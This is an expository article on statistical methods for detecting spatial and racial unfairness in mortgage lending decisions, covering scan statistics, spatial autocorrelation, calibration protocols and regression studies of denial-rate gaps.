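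Xie, He and colleagues (2022) had already built a measure on this idea in *Fairness by “Where”*. They were training a model to identify crops in satellite images of California's Central Valley and wanted it to be about equally accurate everywhere. They drew many grids with different numbers of rows and columns, calculated how much accuracy varied among the cells of each grid, and summarised the results. If most grids show little variation, one badly drawn grid can't change the overall result much.

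Sacharidis and colleagues call the averaged version MeanVar. For approval rates and K different grids, it is

MeanVar = (Var₁ + Var₂ + … + Var_K) / K

where Var₁ is the variance of the approval rate across the cells of the first grid, and so on. A lower value is supposed to mean a fairer lender.

### Why MeanVar ranks a fair map below an unfair one

MeanVar gives a cell with one application the same weight as a cell with a thousand. To show how this can mislead, Sacharidis and colleagues made two artificial maps with 10,000 outcomes each, half of them positive. For the fair map, they took random locations in Florida from LAR and decided each outcome by a simulated coin toss. For the unfair map, they spread the points evenly over a rectangle and gave the left half twice as many positive outcomes as the right, so the positive rates were about 67% and 33%. A higher MeanVar should indicate less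 fairness, but averaged over 100 grids with 10 to 40 splits in each direction, it was 0.0522 for the fair map and 0.0431 for the unfair one.

A rough calculation explains these numbers. On the unfair map, the rate in each half differs from the overall average of 1/2 by 1/6, which contributes (1/6)² ≈ 0.028 to the variance. An average grid has around 625 cells, so each cell holds about 16 outcomes, and chance variation in samples that small adds about 0.015. The total is 0.043, as reported. The fair map has no real disparity, so all of its 0.0522 comes from chance. If its points had been evenly spread, chance would have contributed only about 0.017, and MeanVar would have ranked the two maps correctly.

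But mortgage applications in Florida cluster in the cities, and many grid cells contain only one or two. A cell with a single outcome has a rate of either 0% or 100%, half a unit from the average, so it contributes 0.25, nine times what a cell on the unfair map contributes through real disparity. This problem barely arises in Xie and colleagues' satellite data because the pixels are evenly spaced. For mortgage data, no MeanVar cut-off can reliably separate fair lenders from unfair ones.

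MeanVar is no better at finding suspicious places. Sacharidis and colleagues divided LAR into a 100 by 50 grid and picked out the 50 cells that contributed most to the variance. All 50 were sparse and contained only denials, because an approval rate of 0% is further from the 62% average than a rate of 100% is. The largest, in Iowa, had five applications. Since the bank denied 38% of applications overall, about eight in every thousand cells with five applications (0.38⁵) would be expected to contain only denials by chance.

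### The scan, step by step

The alternative adapts a statistic that Martin Kulldorff published in 1997, which researchers have used to find disease hotspots. It accounts for both the number of applications in each region and how far the region's approval rate is from the rate elsewhere.

Let N be the number of applications and P the number of approvals. The null hypothesis is that every application has the same probability of approval wherever the property is. The best estimate of that probability is the overall approval rate, ρ = P/N, and the likelihood of the observed decisions is

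L₀ = ρ^P × (1 − ρ)^(N − P)

The alternative hypothesis is that some region R has a different approval probability from the rest of the map. Suppose R has n applications and p approvals. The best estimates are then the observed rates inside and outside, q = p/n and r = (P − p)/(N − n), and the likelihood is

L₁(R) = q^p × (1 − q)^(n − p) × r^(P − p) × (1 − r)^(N − n − P + p)

Two rates always fit the data at least as well as one, so L₁(R) is never below L₀. What matters is how much better the fit is, which the scan measures with the difference in logarithms:

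Λ(R) = ln L₁(R) − ln L₀

The auditor calculates Λ for every region on a list drawn up beforehand and keeps the largest value. This maximum will be above zero even for a perfectly fair lender, because some region always has a slightly unusual approval rate.

The auditor runs a Monte Carlo simulation to find out how large a Λ chance can produce. Each simulated map has the same applications at the same points, but each application is approved at random with probability ρ. The auditor scans the same list of regions on each simulated map and records the largest Λ. If the real map's largest Λ ranks k-th from the top among all w maps, including the real one, the p-value is k/w. With 199 simulated maps, a real map that ranks first has a p-value of 1/200 = 0.005, the significance level that Sacharidis and colleagues chose.

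Each simulated map contributes the highest Λ from a full search, so the threshold accounts for the number of places searched. On the 100-by-50 grid, Λ must exceed 9.6 to be significant at that level. For one large region chosen in advance, the threshold would be about 3.9 under standard theory.

The paper states its final decision rule backwards, declaring an algorithm fair if the p-value is below the significance level. Sacharidis and colleagues repeat the error in their slides. A small p-value means that a uniform approval probability would rarely produce a map this uneven, which is evidence against fairness. Their reported results follow the correct rule, but a programmer who implemented the rule as written would label lenders with the most uneven approval rates fair and the others unfair.

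### The strongest region and the weakest

The highest value on the grid belongs to a cell in northern California with almost 8,000 applications, of which the bank approved 84%. Taking the number as exactly 8,000, there were 6,720 approvals inside the cell and 120,566 among the other 198,418 applications, a rate of 60.8%. The applications inside contribute

6,720 × ln(0.84/0.617) + 1,280 × ln(0.16/0.383) ≈ 959

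and a similar calculation for those outside adds about 34. The total is about 990, which agrees with the paper's figure of about 1,000 and is roughly a hundred times the threshold. Chance can't explain this cell.

The benchmark's strongest evidence of unfairness is an unusually high approval rate in northern California, because Sacharidis and colleagues deliberately ignore whether a region's rate is higher or lower than the rest. An unexplained advantage may deserve attention too, but an auditor looking for redlining would want to scan only for regions with lower approval rates, which takes one extra condition in the code.

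For the Iowa cell with five denials, the paper gives a Λ of 0.96. That is the value for a single denial, −ln(0.383), and five denials give about 4.8. This is still only half the threshold of 9.6, so the paper is still right that the cell is unremarkable. On this map, a cell needs about ten denials and no approvals, or about twenty approvals and no denials, to reach the threshold.

### Statistical significance and the size of the gap

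The threshold also determines the smallest gap that the scan can detect. For a region that is small compared with the whole map, the approval rate has to differ from the rest by roughly

√(2 × 9.6 × ρ(1 − ρ) / n)

With ρ = 0.617, this gives:

| Applications in the region | Smallest significant gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 21 |
| 500 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 |
| 8,000 | 2.4 |

The approval rate outside the Californian cell is 60.8%, so the cell would have been significant with a rate of 58% or 63.5%. Its gap of 23 points is nearly ten times the minimum for significance, but other large regions could be significant with gaps that few regulators would care about.

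In small places the scan has the opposite weakness, because it can miss large gaps. About 25 average tracts, with some 100,000 residents, produce only a hundred Bank of America applications, and a gap of 15 points there would go undetected. A bank could deny every application from a single neighbourhood for a year without coming near the threshold, because it might receive only four. This limits the scan's use in redlining cases, since the accusation is usually about neighbourhoods. An auditor could pool several years of data, and could also scan only one metropolitan area, since testing fewer regions lowers the threshold.

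Ranking regions by Λ also mixes up the strength of the evidence with the size of the gap. A region with 8,000 applications and an approval rate 5 points below average scores about 40. One with 100 applications and a rate 30 points below average scores about 18, although applicants there fare much worse. An auditor who wants to know where the harm is greatest should list the gap and its margin of error beside every flagged region.

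### How many regions the scan flagged

On the 100-by-50 grid, the scan flagged 59 cells, mostly in areas with many applications. In a second exercise, Sacharidis and colleagues dropped the grid and used a clustering algorithm to choose 100 centres among the application locations. They drew 20 squares around each centre, with sides from 0.1 to 2 degrees (roughly 10 to 200 kilometres). Of these 2,000 squares, 700 were significant.

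Many of the 700 squares count the same applications, because squares around the same centre contain one another and squares around neighbouring centres overlap, so there are fewer than 700 separate problems. Sacharidis and colleagues went through the centres in sequence, kept the highest-scoring square at each, and arrived at 28 squares that don't overlap. The number probably depends to some degree on the order of the centres, since a square kept early can exclude a stronger one nearby. One of the smallest of the 28, near Tampa, has 473 applications, while a much larger one centred on Orlando has 4,783.

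The share of squares that were significant, 35%, partly reflects their placement, because their centres lie among clusters of applications, where even modest gaps are significant. The result shows that Bank of America's approval rate varies across the country, as expected from the state and city counts for all lenders.

It is less clear how reliably the scan finds a region that really is unfair. It classified both artificial maps correctly, but the unfair one had a 33-point gap between two halves with 5,000 outcomes each, which is about as easy as a test can be. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, point out that the 2023 paper never measured how often the scan detects unfairness or how accurately it locates it. They also find it unclear how far the scan escapes the modifiable areal unit problem. The boundaries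 still matter because a scan that uses only squares can't isolate regions of other shapes. If a bank avoids a narrow strip along a railway line, every square that covers the strip will also include streets where the bank lends normally. Adding more shapes would help, but it would also raise the threshold for all of them.

### A bank's decisions treated as an algorithm's output

Sacharidis and colleagues define their method for a classification model, software that takes in facts about a person and returns a yes or a no. Their second real dataset fits this description, because they used it to train a model to predict whether crimes reported in Los Angeles were serious. They then checked whether the model identified serious crimes equally well across the city. It identified 58% of the 61,266 serious crimes in the test data, but only 51% of almost 3,000 in one area of Hollywood. The true answers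 are known, so a flagged area is one where the model makes more mistakes.

LAR contains no model and no correct labels. Its outcomes are a bank's final decisions, which reflect human judgement as well as software. According to a footnote in the paper, in practice an algorithm would compute a credit score and a person would decide, in which case the fairness requirement should apply to the scores, but the public file doesn't contain them. Counterfactual pairs can't be tested either, because nobody can rerun Bank of America's decisions from 2021. A low approval rate in a flagged region could come from the software, the appraisers or one branch manager, and the scan can't distinguish between these causes.

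A lender that ignores location can also fail the test. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is below 43% and rejects the rest. If 70% of applicants in one region and 60% in another are below the limit, the approval rates differ by ten percentage points. With 8,000 applications from each region, the scan will find overwhelming evidence of spatial unfairness. Regional differences in loan type can have the same effect, since the paper describes no filter for loan purpose, product or property type.

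The simulated maps also treat each decision as an independent draw, but real applications from the same area share appraisers, employers, loan officers and sometimes a building. This produces spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Saxena and colleagues note that it violates the independence assumption of many standard tests. Even slight autocorrelation matters when samples are large. If approval rates in large regions varied for harmless reasons with a standard deviation of 3 points, over 40% of regions with 8,000 applications would exceed the 2.4-point gap needed for significance.

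Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, studied this problem in simulated cities where they knew which systems were fair. Their test was set to wrongly flag 5% of fair systems. It flagged 15.9% when its null hypothesis didn't allow for legitimate clustering, and up to 21.0% when they borrowed the threshold from a different population. Calibrating the test on the audited population brought the rate back to between 3.4% and 6.2%. These percentages don't carry over to the scan, because the study used its own measure of disparity. The scan does share the first flaw, since its null hypothesis allows no regional variation, but it avoids the second by simulating a new threshold for each map.

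The scan can still help a regulator decide which of a bank's loan files to open first. Sacharidis and colleagues say an auditor should then investigate whether the differences in flagged regions are justified.

### Later scans and attempts at repair

Most of the later methods have been tried on something other than mortgages. Lettich and colleagues extend the scan from one location per person to all the places where someone regularly spends time. Each group consists of people who share a combination of places, such as a place of worship, a discount supermarket and a residential block. They illustrate the method with a loan model that approves 40% of such a group and 60% of everyone else, but they test it on thousands of synthetic datasets into which they inserted unfairness. The method detected the unfairness effectively, but how accurately it located the unfairness depended on the grid's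 resolution. HMDA records couldn't support such an audit because they list only one property per application and don't track the applicant's movements.

*B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of similarly qualified individuals instead of regions, giving more weight to pairs whose surroundings differ in minority share. It produces a probability distribution for the disparity, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. The paper demonstrates the method on data from the news organisation ProPublica. Before comparing people, the method subtracts from each qualification the part that location predicts. This would be contentious in mortgage lending because someone with an average income for a rich suburb would count as comparable to someone with an average income for a poor town, although the first can afford a much larger loan.

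The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Breast Cancer, Race and Place Project*, a public health mapping project, uses HMDA records for 2010 to 2017 to calculate measures of lending bias for 389 metropolitan areas. It includes only conventional loans to buy owner-occupied homes, uses the applicant's income and the loan amount, and correctly treats the tract as the property's. Pooling eight years of data allows finer geographic detail. These choices remove several of the confounds in LAR, but the public records for those years had no debt-to-income ratios or credit scores.

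Other researchers try to reduce spatial disparities in models. Xie and colleagues check a model's accuracy in each grid cell during training, then make the model learn more from cells where it is doing worse than expected. They keep changing the grid so that the model doesn't become fair for only one set of boundaries. *PROMIS* (2025) adjusts a trained model's output and doesn't need its training data. It minimises a measure of spatial bias that runs from 0 to 1 and is designed to resist gerrymandering, while limiting how much the model's performance can change.

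Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023), in *Fair Spatial Indexing*, give loan approval as a motivating example and redraw the neighbourhoods that a model uses as an input. Their goal is calibration, meaning that about 70% of people with a score of 70% should be positive cases. They train a model, redraw the neighbourhoods to reduce the gap between average scores and actual outcomes, and train it again. They also prove that dividing neighbourhoods more finely can never lower their measure of total error, so merging neighbourhoods can never raise it. If scores are 10 points too low in one neighbourhood and 10 points too high in an equally large one next door, merging the two reduces the error from 10 points to zero without changing any resident's score. An auditor should therefore compare models on the same boundaries.

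Saxena and colleagues object that decisions based on location alone are not unlawful, and that researchers rarely check whether equalising outcomes across regions helps the racial groups they say they are concerned about. In mortgage lending, it might not help them. García and Garriga found that since 2022 denial rates have been highest in tracts where fewer than 10% of residents belong to minorities, so a lender that equalised approval rates across regions could direct many of the extra loans to the whitest tracts in the country.

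## Deciding which regional differences a fair lender may show

Equalising approval rates across regions can widen racial gaps in approval. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from a rural region, 950 from White applicants and 50 from Black applicants, and approves 70% of each group. In a city, it approves 88% of 600 White applicants and 68% of 400 Black applicants, or 80% overall. A spatial audit shows that the rural approval rate is ten points lower, so the lender closes the regional gap by raising the rural rate to 80% for both groups. Across the two regions combined, the White approval rate rises from 77% to 83%, but the Black rate rises only from 68% to 69%, so the racial gap grows from about 9 points to 14.

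Saxena and colleagues, who criticize spatial fairness research, want researchers to "close the loop" by measuring bias against protected groups before and after a correction, along with any loss of accuracy. This recommendation suits methods that change decisions better than it suits the scan, which only flags regions. For an audit, the equivalent would be to check whether minority applicants fare worse than comparable White applicants in the flagged regions.

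### The legal objection to location-only tests

Saxena and colleagues' other objection is that US law doesn't forbid decisions based on location alone. They apply it to the scan, to Xie and colleagues' work on satellite images, and to two definitions from an earlier paper by Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi. One definition is for decisions based on distance, such as a shop sending vouchers to people living nearby, and the other is for decisions based on zones. Shahabi co-wrote both the earlier paper and the criticism of it.

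In mortgage lending, a location-only test can flag lawful conduct and miss illegal discrimination. A bank that stops lending in one county because it has closed its office there fails the test, but it breaks no fair lending law unless race was the motive or the policy has an unlawful disparate impact. A bank that approves 80% of applications in every region passes, even if it turns down Black applicants whose finances match those of White applicants it accepts in the same region.

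Saxena and colleagues proposed protecting location and race jointly at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Applicants who differ only in race, location or both should get similar decisions. They argue that US courts have extended protection to traits that people can't reasonably change, and that many poor families can't choose where to live. Landlords turn away families with housing vouchers, for example, even when the voucher would cover the rent. They also point to Illinois, where one bill to stop insurers from using zip codes failed and a legislator introduced another in 2023.

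This argument for changing the law is in tension with their complaint that other researchers ignore current law. It is also stronger for refinancing, where applicants usually already live in the house, than for purchases, where they are choosing a new one. Saxena and colleagues accept that location can provide legitimate information, such as local crime rates in mortgage underwriting. But if a lender may consider the crime rate, two otherwise identical applicants can get different decisions because of where the house is, which their joint rule forbids.

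Saxena and colleagues answer three objections to their approach. The first is that spatial inequality is structural, so adjusting a mortgage model distracts from policy reform. They reply that lending systems also reshape cities, and that technical limits can stop these systems from making inequality worse while reform takes hold. The second objection is that ordinary fairness methods are enough. They reply that those methods assume independent observations and give results that depend on where boundaries are drawn. This is their best-supported reply, since both problems are measurable. The third objection, which lenders may raise, is that fairness constraints raise costs and so harm the people they are meant to help. Saxena and colleagues concede a short-term cost but expect lenders to gain from avoiding regulatory trouble, keeping customers' trust and finding unmet demand in neglected neighbourhoods.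 They do not estimate these gains.

### Comparing matched regions

A year earlier, *Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework* (Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi, 2025) had included race in the test itself. As Lettich and colleagues describe it, the auditor divides the map into cells and summarises the people in each cell by the protected trait and, separately, by the traits that a decision-maker may consider. The auditor then looks for pairs of cells that are similar in the permitted traits but differ in the protected one, and uses a modified scan statistic to test whether their outcomes differ. The modified scan compares each region with its match, rather than with the rest of the map as the original does.

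Suppose such a test compares two areas with similar incomes and debts, one mostly White and one mostly Black, with 400 applications each. The lender approves 320 in the first (80%) and 280 in the second (70%). The log-likelihood is −444.5 if each area has its own approval rate and −449.9 if they share a rate of 75%, a difference of about 5.4. For one pair chosen in advance, this is well above the threshold of 3.9 at the 0.005 level. But a grid of 5,000 cells has about 12.5 million possible pairs, and even after matching eliminates most of them, the search needs a higher threshold.

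Under this framework, Bank of America's 84% approval rate in northern California would count against it only if the bank approved fewer applications in a financially similar area with a different racial makeup. That is much closer to what a fair lending investigator wants to know. The weak point is the measure of similarity, which Lettich and colleagues note depends on the task and may require deep knowledge of the field. An auditor with the public HMDA file also can't match areas on credit scores.

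Matching areas on averages would add a further problem, because two areas with the same average can have different approval rates even when the lender applies one rule to both. Suppose the average debt-to-income ratio is 40% in two areas, but in one every applicant is at 40%, while in the other half are at 30% and half at 50%. A lender with a limit of 43% approves everyone in the first area and half the applicants in the second.

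Lettich and colleagues also find that someone could still hide unfair treatment by redrawing the cells to merge an affected area with fairly treated neighbours. The framework has no principled way to choose cell size, and Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi did not measure how often it detects unfairness or how accurately it identifies where the unfairness occurs.

### Why clustered decisions mislead ordinary tests

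Matching deals only with differences that the auditor has measured. It doesn't remove the spatial autocorrelation that arises when neighbouring applications share an appraiser or a large local employer. A standard measure of this clustering is Moran's I:

I = (n/W) × Σ w_ij (y_i − ȳ)(y_j − ȳ) / Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is the approval rate in tract i, ȳ is the average over all n tracts, w_ij is the weight for tracts i and j (for example, 1 if they are adjacent and 0 otherwise), and W is the sum of the weights. Four tracts in a row with rates of 80%, 80%, 60% and 60% give I = 0.33. If the same four rates alternate, the average and spread stay the same, but I = −1.

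Clustering matters because a hundred similar decisions carry less information than a hundred independent ones. If any two decisions in an area have a correlation of c, the variance of the area's approval rate is larger than under independence by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)c

For 400 applications and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 5. With an approval rate of 80%, the standard deviation rises from 2 points to 4.5, as if the area had 80 applications. An analyst who assumed independence would consider a 5-point gap significant, but harmless variation would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

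The problem gets worse when the auditor compares approval rates across racial groups, because residential segregation makes race cluster geographically too. *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra, 2021) illustrates this with a map of tiles marked high or low on a demographic trait. Someone selects six tiles, and an auditor declares bias if the selection rate for one kind of tile is more than 1.2 times the rate for the other. When the selection is random, the auditor declares bias 60.84% of the time. When the six tiles must form a two-by-three rectangle, every possible choice contains four tiles of one kind and two of the other, so the auditor always declares bias.

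The 60.84% figure matches a map of 16 tiles, eight of each kind, on which any split other than three and three counts as bias. With such small numbers, the rule was unreliable even without clustering, and clustering made it worse.

Simulations by Majumdar and colleagues isolate the effect of clustering better. The researchers generated an outcome and a demographic trait independently for 2,080 small census areas in Chicago and made both cluster geographically. Standard tests found a link between the two more often than the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. The rate fell below 5% after spatial filtering, which removes from each variable the broad patterns that the areas' locations can explain and compares what is left. In other simulations, where the trait and outcome were linked, filtering did not reduce how often the test found the link.

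The auditor still has to specify which places count as neighbours. In Majumdar and colleagues' data on Chicago's bike-share stations, the standardised Moran's I, a measure of spatial clustering, ranged from 1.9 to 107 for the presence of a station, depending on how neighbours were defined. The clustering was statistically significant under every definition.

Filtering also cannot establish why a pattern exists. In *Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time*, Majumdar (2023) lists several sources of spatial bias that often occur together. One is a real difference between places, as when minority residents live in a flood-prone part of a city. Another is what he calls mental maps, which are ideas about places shaped by history and prejudice. A lender that charges for flood risk and a lender that avoids a district because of its reputation could produce the same map of denials. Evidence can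 partly settle whether a neighbourhood affects a loan's risk, but someone still has to decide which risks a lender may pass on to the neighbourhood's residents.

### A protocol that makes the choice explicit

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, by Jafta and colleagues, proposes that a regulator make this choice openly, before anyone examines the decisions. The protocol has six steps:

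1. The regulator declares which facts make two applicants comparable.
2. The regulator declares how much regional variation in outcomes a fair system may show.
3. The auditor maps the protected group's share of residents and the regional pattern in each financial fact, without using the decisions.
4. The auditor calculates the disparity between comparable applicants, including its uncertainty.
5. The auditor simulates a fair system's decisions in the same place and checks whether the real disparity is unusually large.
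6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the declarations behind it.

The disparity measure in step 4 is B-Fair. For each pair of applicants i and j, let w_ij be a weight that is larger the more alike their finances are, and let π_i be the protected group's estimated share of residents at i's location. Let Δ_ij be 1 if the applicant from the area with the higher share was denied and the other approved, and 0 otherwise. Then

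T = Σ w_ij |π_i − π_j| Δ_ij / Σ w_ij

The sums cover pairs of applicants with similar finances. If one house is in an area with a 70% minority share, the other is in an area with a 20% share, and the lender denies only the first application, the pair adds 0.5 times its weight to the numerator.

Even a perfectly fair lender scores above zero. If it denies each applicant independently with probability 0.2, the chance that it denies the first of these two and approves the second is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the pair contributes 0.08 on average. A fair lender's score therefore depends on how segregated the city is and which applicants are comparable to each other, so a threshold that works in one city can fail in another.

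B-Fair also doesn't capture unequal treatment that is unrelated to an area's minority share. If a bank denies a Black applicant and approves a White one with the same finances for the house next door, a fair lending examiner would regard this as clear disparate treatment, but |π_i − π_j| is close to zero, so the pair adds almost nothing to the measure. B-Fair is suited to detecting redlining and has to be used alongside a comparison of applicants within neighbourhoods.

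Step 1 includes B-Fair's contentious rule, which subtracts from each financial fact the part that location predicts. Jafta and colleagues accept that location should count for flood insurance, but not for a credit score that is lower merely because the borrower lives in a poor neighbourhood. Mortgage lending involves both kinds of case, because the loan depends on the borrower's finances and on the house. A regulator who disagrees with the subtraction has to say so at this stage.

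For step 2, the auditor lays a square grid of points over the city, with r points along each side. The fair model can raise or lower the chance of denial smoothly around each point. In a square city 30 kilometres across, r = 2 puts the points 30 kilometres apart and allows only broad gradients, while r = 6 puts them 6 kilometres apart and allows differences between districts. The model includes applicants' finances but not race or the area's minority share. In step 5, the auditor fits the model to the real decisions, uses it to simulate 499 sets of decisions, and calculates T for each set.

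### How the declared scale changes a verdict

Two hypothetical lenders show how much depends on step 2. Each receives 400 applications from comparable applicants in each of four districts, which run west to east across a city.

| District | Minority share (%) | Lender X approves (%) | Lender Y approves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 10 | 86 | 86 |
| Centre-west | 20 | 82 | 82 |
| Centre-east | 60 | 76 | 68 |
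| East | 50 | 72 | 72 |

If the regulator accepts no regional variation as legitimate, both lenders fail. Lender X approves 84% of applications in the western half and 74% in the eastern half, where more minority residents live. By chance alone, the difference between the halves would have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

Now suppose the regulator accepts a steady gradient across the city, perhaps because house prices are less stable towards the east. The best-fitting straight line for Lender X predicts approval rates of 86.2%, 81.4%, 76.6% and 71.8%. No district is more than 0.6 points from its prediction, so Lender X passes. Lender Y still fails, because its line predicts 74.2% in the centre-east, where the actual rate is 68%. That shortfall of about 6 points is roughly three times the standard deviation for one district.

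If the regulator lets each district have its own level, the model fits both lenders perfectly, so neither can fail the audit, even if Lender Y's loan officers openly avoid the centre-east.

The decisions are the same under all three declarations. Data from more applications would make the estimate of the gradient more precise, but it wouldn't show whether Lender X was responding to unstable prices or to the people living in the east. Outside evidence about prices and losses could help, but the regulator would still have to decide whether a lender may act on it.

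### How often the protocol gets the answer right

Jafta and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated cities of 800 residents each, typically 500 per condition. In the unfair cities, the chance of a bad outcome rose with the area's minority share. In the main comparison, both fair and unfair cities also had harmless regional clustering at nearly the same scale as residential segregation, which makes the two especially hard to tell apart.

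| Audit | Fair cities flagged (%) | Unfair cities flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True finances and minority shares known: | | |
| No regional variation allowed | 15.9 | 64.6 |
| Threshold borrowed from cities without clustering | 21.0 | 68.4 |
| Calibrated on the city itself, r = 3 | 6.2 | 43.8 |
| Finances and minority shares estimated from data: | | |
| Threshold borrowed from cities without clustering | 9.2 | 27.4 |
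| Calibrated on the city itself, r = 3 | 3.4 | 22.4 |

The most striking improvement, from 21.0% to 6.2%, requires information that no real auditor can have. In a realistic audit, local calibration reduces false alarms from 9.2% to 3.4% but also lowers detection from 27.4% to 22.4%. That is a reasonable trade, but the audit then misses more than three-quarters of unfair cities.

With detection this low, passing the audit only slightly raises the probability that a lender is fair. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lenders are unfair and these rates apply. The audit flags about 22 unfair lenders and 31 fair ones. Among the 947 that pass, about 8% are unfair, compared with 10% before the audit. Jafta and colleagues say that a failure to flag a system is weak evidence that it is fair.

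The choice of scale has a large effect on these rates. With the true finances and minority shares known, the results for different grids were:

| Points per side (r) | Fair cities flagged (%) | Unfair cities flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 46.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 11.0 |

At r = 2, the grid is too coarse for the fair model to follow the harmless clustering, so the audit flags fair cities at twice the intended rate of 5%. At r = 5 or 6, the model can follow the boundaries of minority areas, and it fits most of the discrimination as if it were harmless. A lender that could choose the grid would therefore choose a fine one. Jafta and colleagues fixed r = 3 before they examined the calibrated results, and they want regulators to require auditors to report the verdicts for coarser and finer grids as well.

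A borrowed threshold can also flag a fair city and miss an unfair one. In two cities that Jafta and colleagues picked as illustrations, the borrowed threshold was 0.0441. The fair city scored 0.0468, above the threshold, but fair decisions there would often score that high. The unfair city scored 0.0405, below the threshold, even though fair decisions there would exceed 0.0396 only 5% of the time. Local calibration classified both cities correctly.

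False alarms could be more common with mortgage data than in the simulations, because larger samples expose small errors in the fair model. As the simulated cities grew from 400 to 1,600 residents, the share of fair cities flagged at r = 3 rose from 5.0% to 10.2%, even with the true finances and minority shares known. Bank of America's file for 2021 has over 200,000 decisions. An auditor might need a finer grid to limit false alarms, but the fair model could then absorb more of the discrimination.

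The requirement to declare the scale before seeing the decisions is also hard to apply to HMDA data, because past years' decisions are already public. A regulator could commit to a scale before the next annual release, but anyone who had studied earlier files would have a good idea of which verdict each scale was likely to produce.

### The Chicago insurance example

B-Fair's only demonstration on real data concerns car insurance in Chicago, although Jafta and colleagues call the data a recidivism dataset in the abstract of their paper on the measure. The data, from an investigation by ProPublica and Consumer Reports, give the premiums insurers charged in each ZIP code for one standard customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The only measure of risk is insurers' average claim costs in the area. The B-Fair results imply that premiums were about 11–12% higher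 in areas with a larger minority share, close to ProPublica's finding that 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10% more in mostly minority ZIP codes than in comparably risky White ones.

The statistical result is less secure than it looks. The basic estimate of T was 0.0037, just below the threshold of 0.00372, with a p-value of 0.068. After the analysis allowed for uncertainty in the map of minority shares and in the risk measure, the average estimate rose to 0.0040, and all 500 estimates exceeded the threshold. Jafta and colleagues treat this as decisive, but allowing for more uncertainty would not normally make a doubtful result certain. The comparison is sound only if the threshold comes from data that went through the same procedure.

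The insurance analysis also set its threshold by shuffling the data, which usually removes any regional clustering. Premiums in Chicago cluster strongly, with a Moran's I above 0.40. If the shuffling removed that clustering, the threshold rests on the assumption that fair premiums show no regional pattern. The same assumption led the simulated audits to flag 15.9% of fair cities.

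## Regressions that hold the applicant's finances constant

Economists usually use a regression to estimate how much more often lenders deny one racial group than another when the applicants' recorded finances are the same. This method addresses the legal question of disparate treatment more directly than a comparison of regions does. The estimated gaps in denial rates have ranged from about 1 to 10 percentage points, depending on the group, the period and what the researchers knew about each applicant's credit.

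### What the coefficient means

The simplest version is a linear probability model. For each application i,

Denied_i = α + β × Black_i + γ₁x₁ᵢ + γ₂x₂ᵢ + … + e_i

Denied is 1 if the lender denied the application and 0 if the lender approved it. Black is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one. The x terms are controls, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio, and e is the part of Denied that the other terms don't explain. If β is 0.03, lenders deny Black applicants 3 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same values of every control.

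The estimate is biased if the model leaves out a factor z that affects denials and differs between the groups. In a linear model, the estimated coefficient is

β + γ_z × δ

where γ_z is the effect of z on denial, and δ is the difference in z between Black and White applicants who have the same controls.

Suppose a lender denies 5% of applicants with good credit scores and 25% of those with poor ones, whatever their race. Among applicants with the same income and debts, half of the Black applicants and a fifth of the White applicants have poor scores. The lender therefore denies 15% of the Black applicants and 9% of the White ones. A regression without credit scores shows a gap of 6 percentage points (20 × 0.3), although the lender ignores race. If the lender also denied Black applicants at both score levels 2 points more often because of race, the regression would show a gap of 8 points without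 credit scores and 2 points with them.

### The Boston study and its critics

The first application-level HMDA data showed that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White applicants. Lenders argued that factors missing from the data, such as credit histories and debts, explained the gap (Boston Fed, 2020). With help from other regulators, the Boston Fed tested this claim by surveying a large sample of Boston-area applications, for which lenders voluntarily supplied the missing details.

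The resulting paper, by Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, became the benchmark for later work. Minority applicants did have more debt, higher loan-to-value ratios and weaker credit histories. After adjusting for these and other characteristics, Munnell and colleagues found that the ratio of minority to White denial rates fell from 2.7 to about 1.6. If the White rate were 10%, the minority rate would fall from 27% to 16%, so the added information would account for about two-thirds of the gap. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version in 1996. It put the remaining gap at about 8 percentage points, according to Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*

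Critics said that the study still left out important variables, used the wrong statistical model, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. Browne and Tootell (1995), two of the original researchers, replied in detail. Even after making changes to address the concerns of some of the strongest critics, they found that race affected an applicant's chance of getting a mortgage in 1990.

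The reply didn't end the dispute. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) reports that in 1998 the economist Glenn Harrison claimed the disparity disappeared once he included other variables. Either way, the Boston data can't show how lenders behave now, because they cover one city in 1990, when human underwriters assessed far more applications without software.

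### The Markup's analysis without credit scores

The public HMDA file has included debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios since the 2018 data, and the news organisation The Markup used them to look for racial disparities nationwide. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes the analysis, which covers 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional loans to buy site-built homes that the applicants would live in. The regression has 17 variables, including income, both ratios, property value and the type and size of the lender, but no credit score.

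The Markup reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as similar White ones. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. These numbers are really odds ratios, because The Markup used logistic regression. The odds of denial are the probability of denial divided by the probability of approval. If similar White applicants have a 5% chance of denial, an odds ratio of 1.8 means Black applicants have an 8.7% chance, which is 1.7 times as high. If the White applicants have a 40% chance, the Black applicants have a 55% chance, which is only 1.4 times as high.

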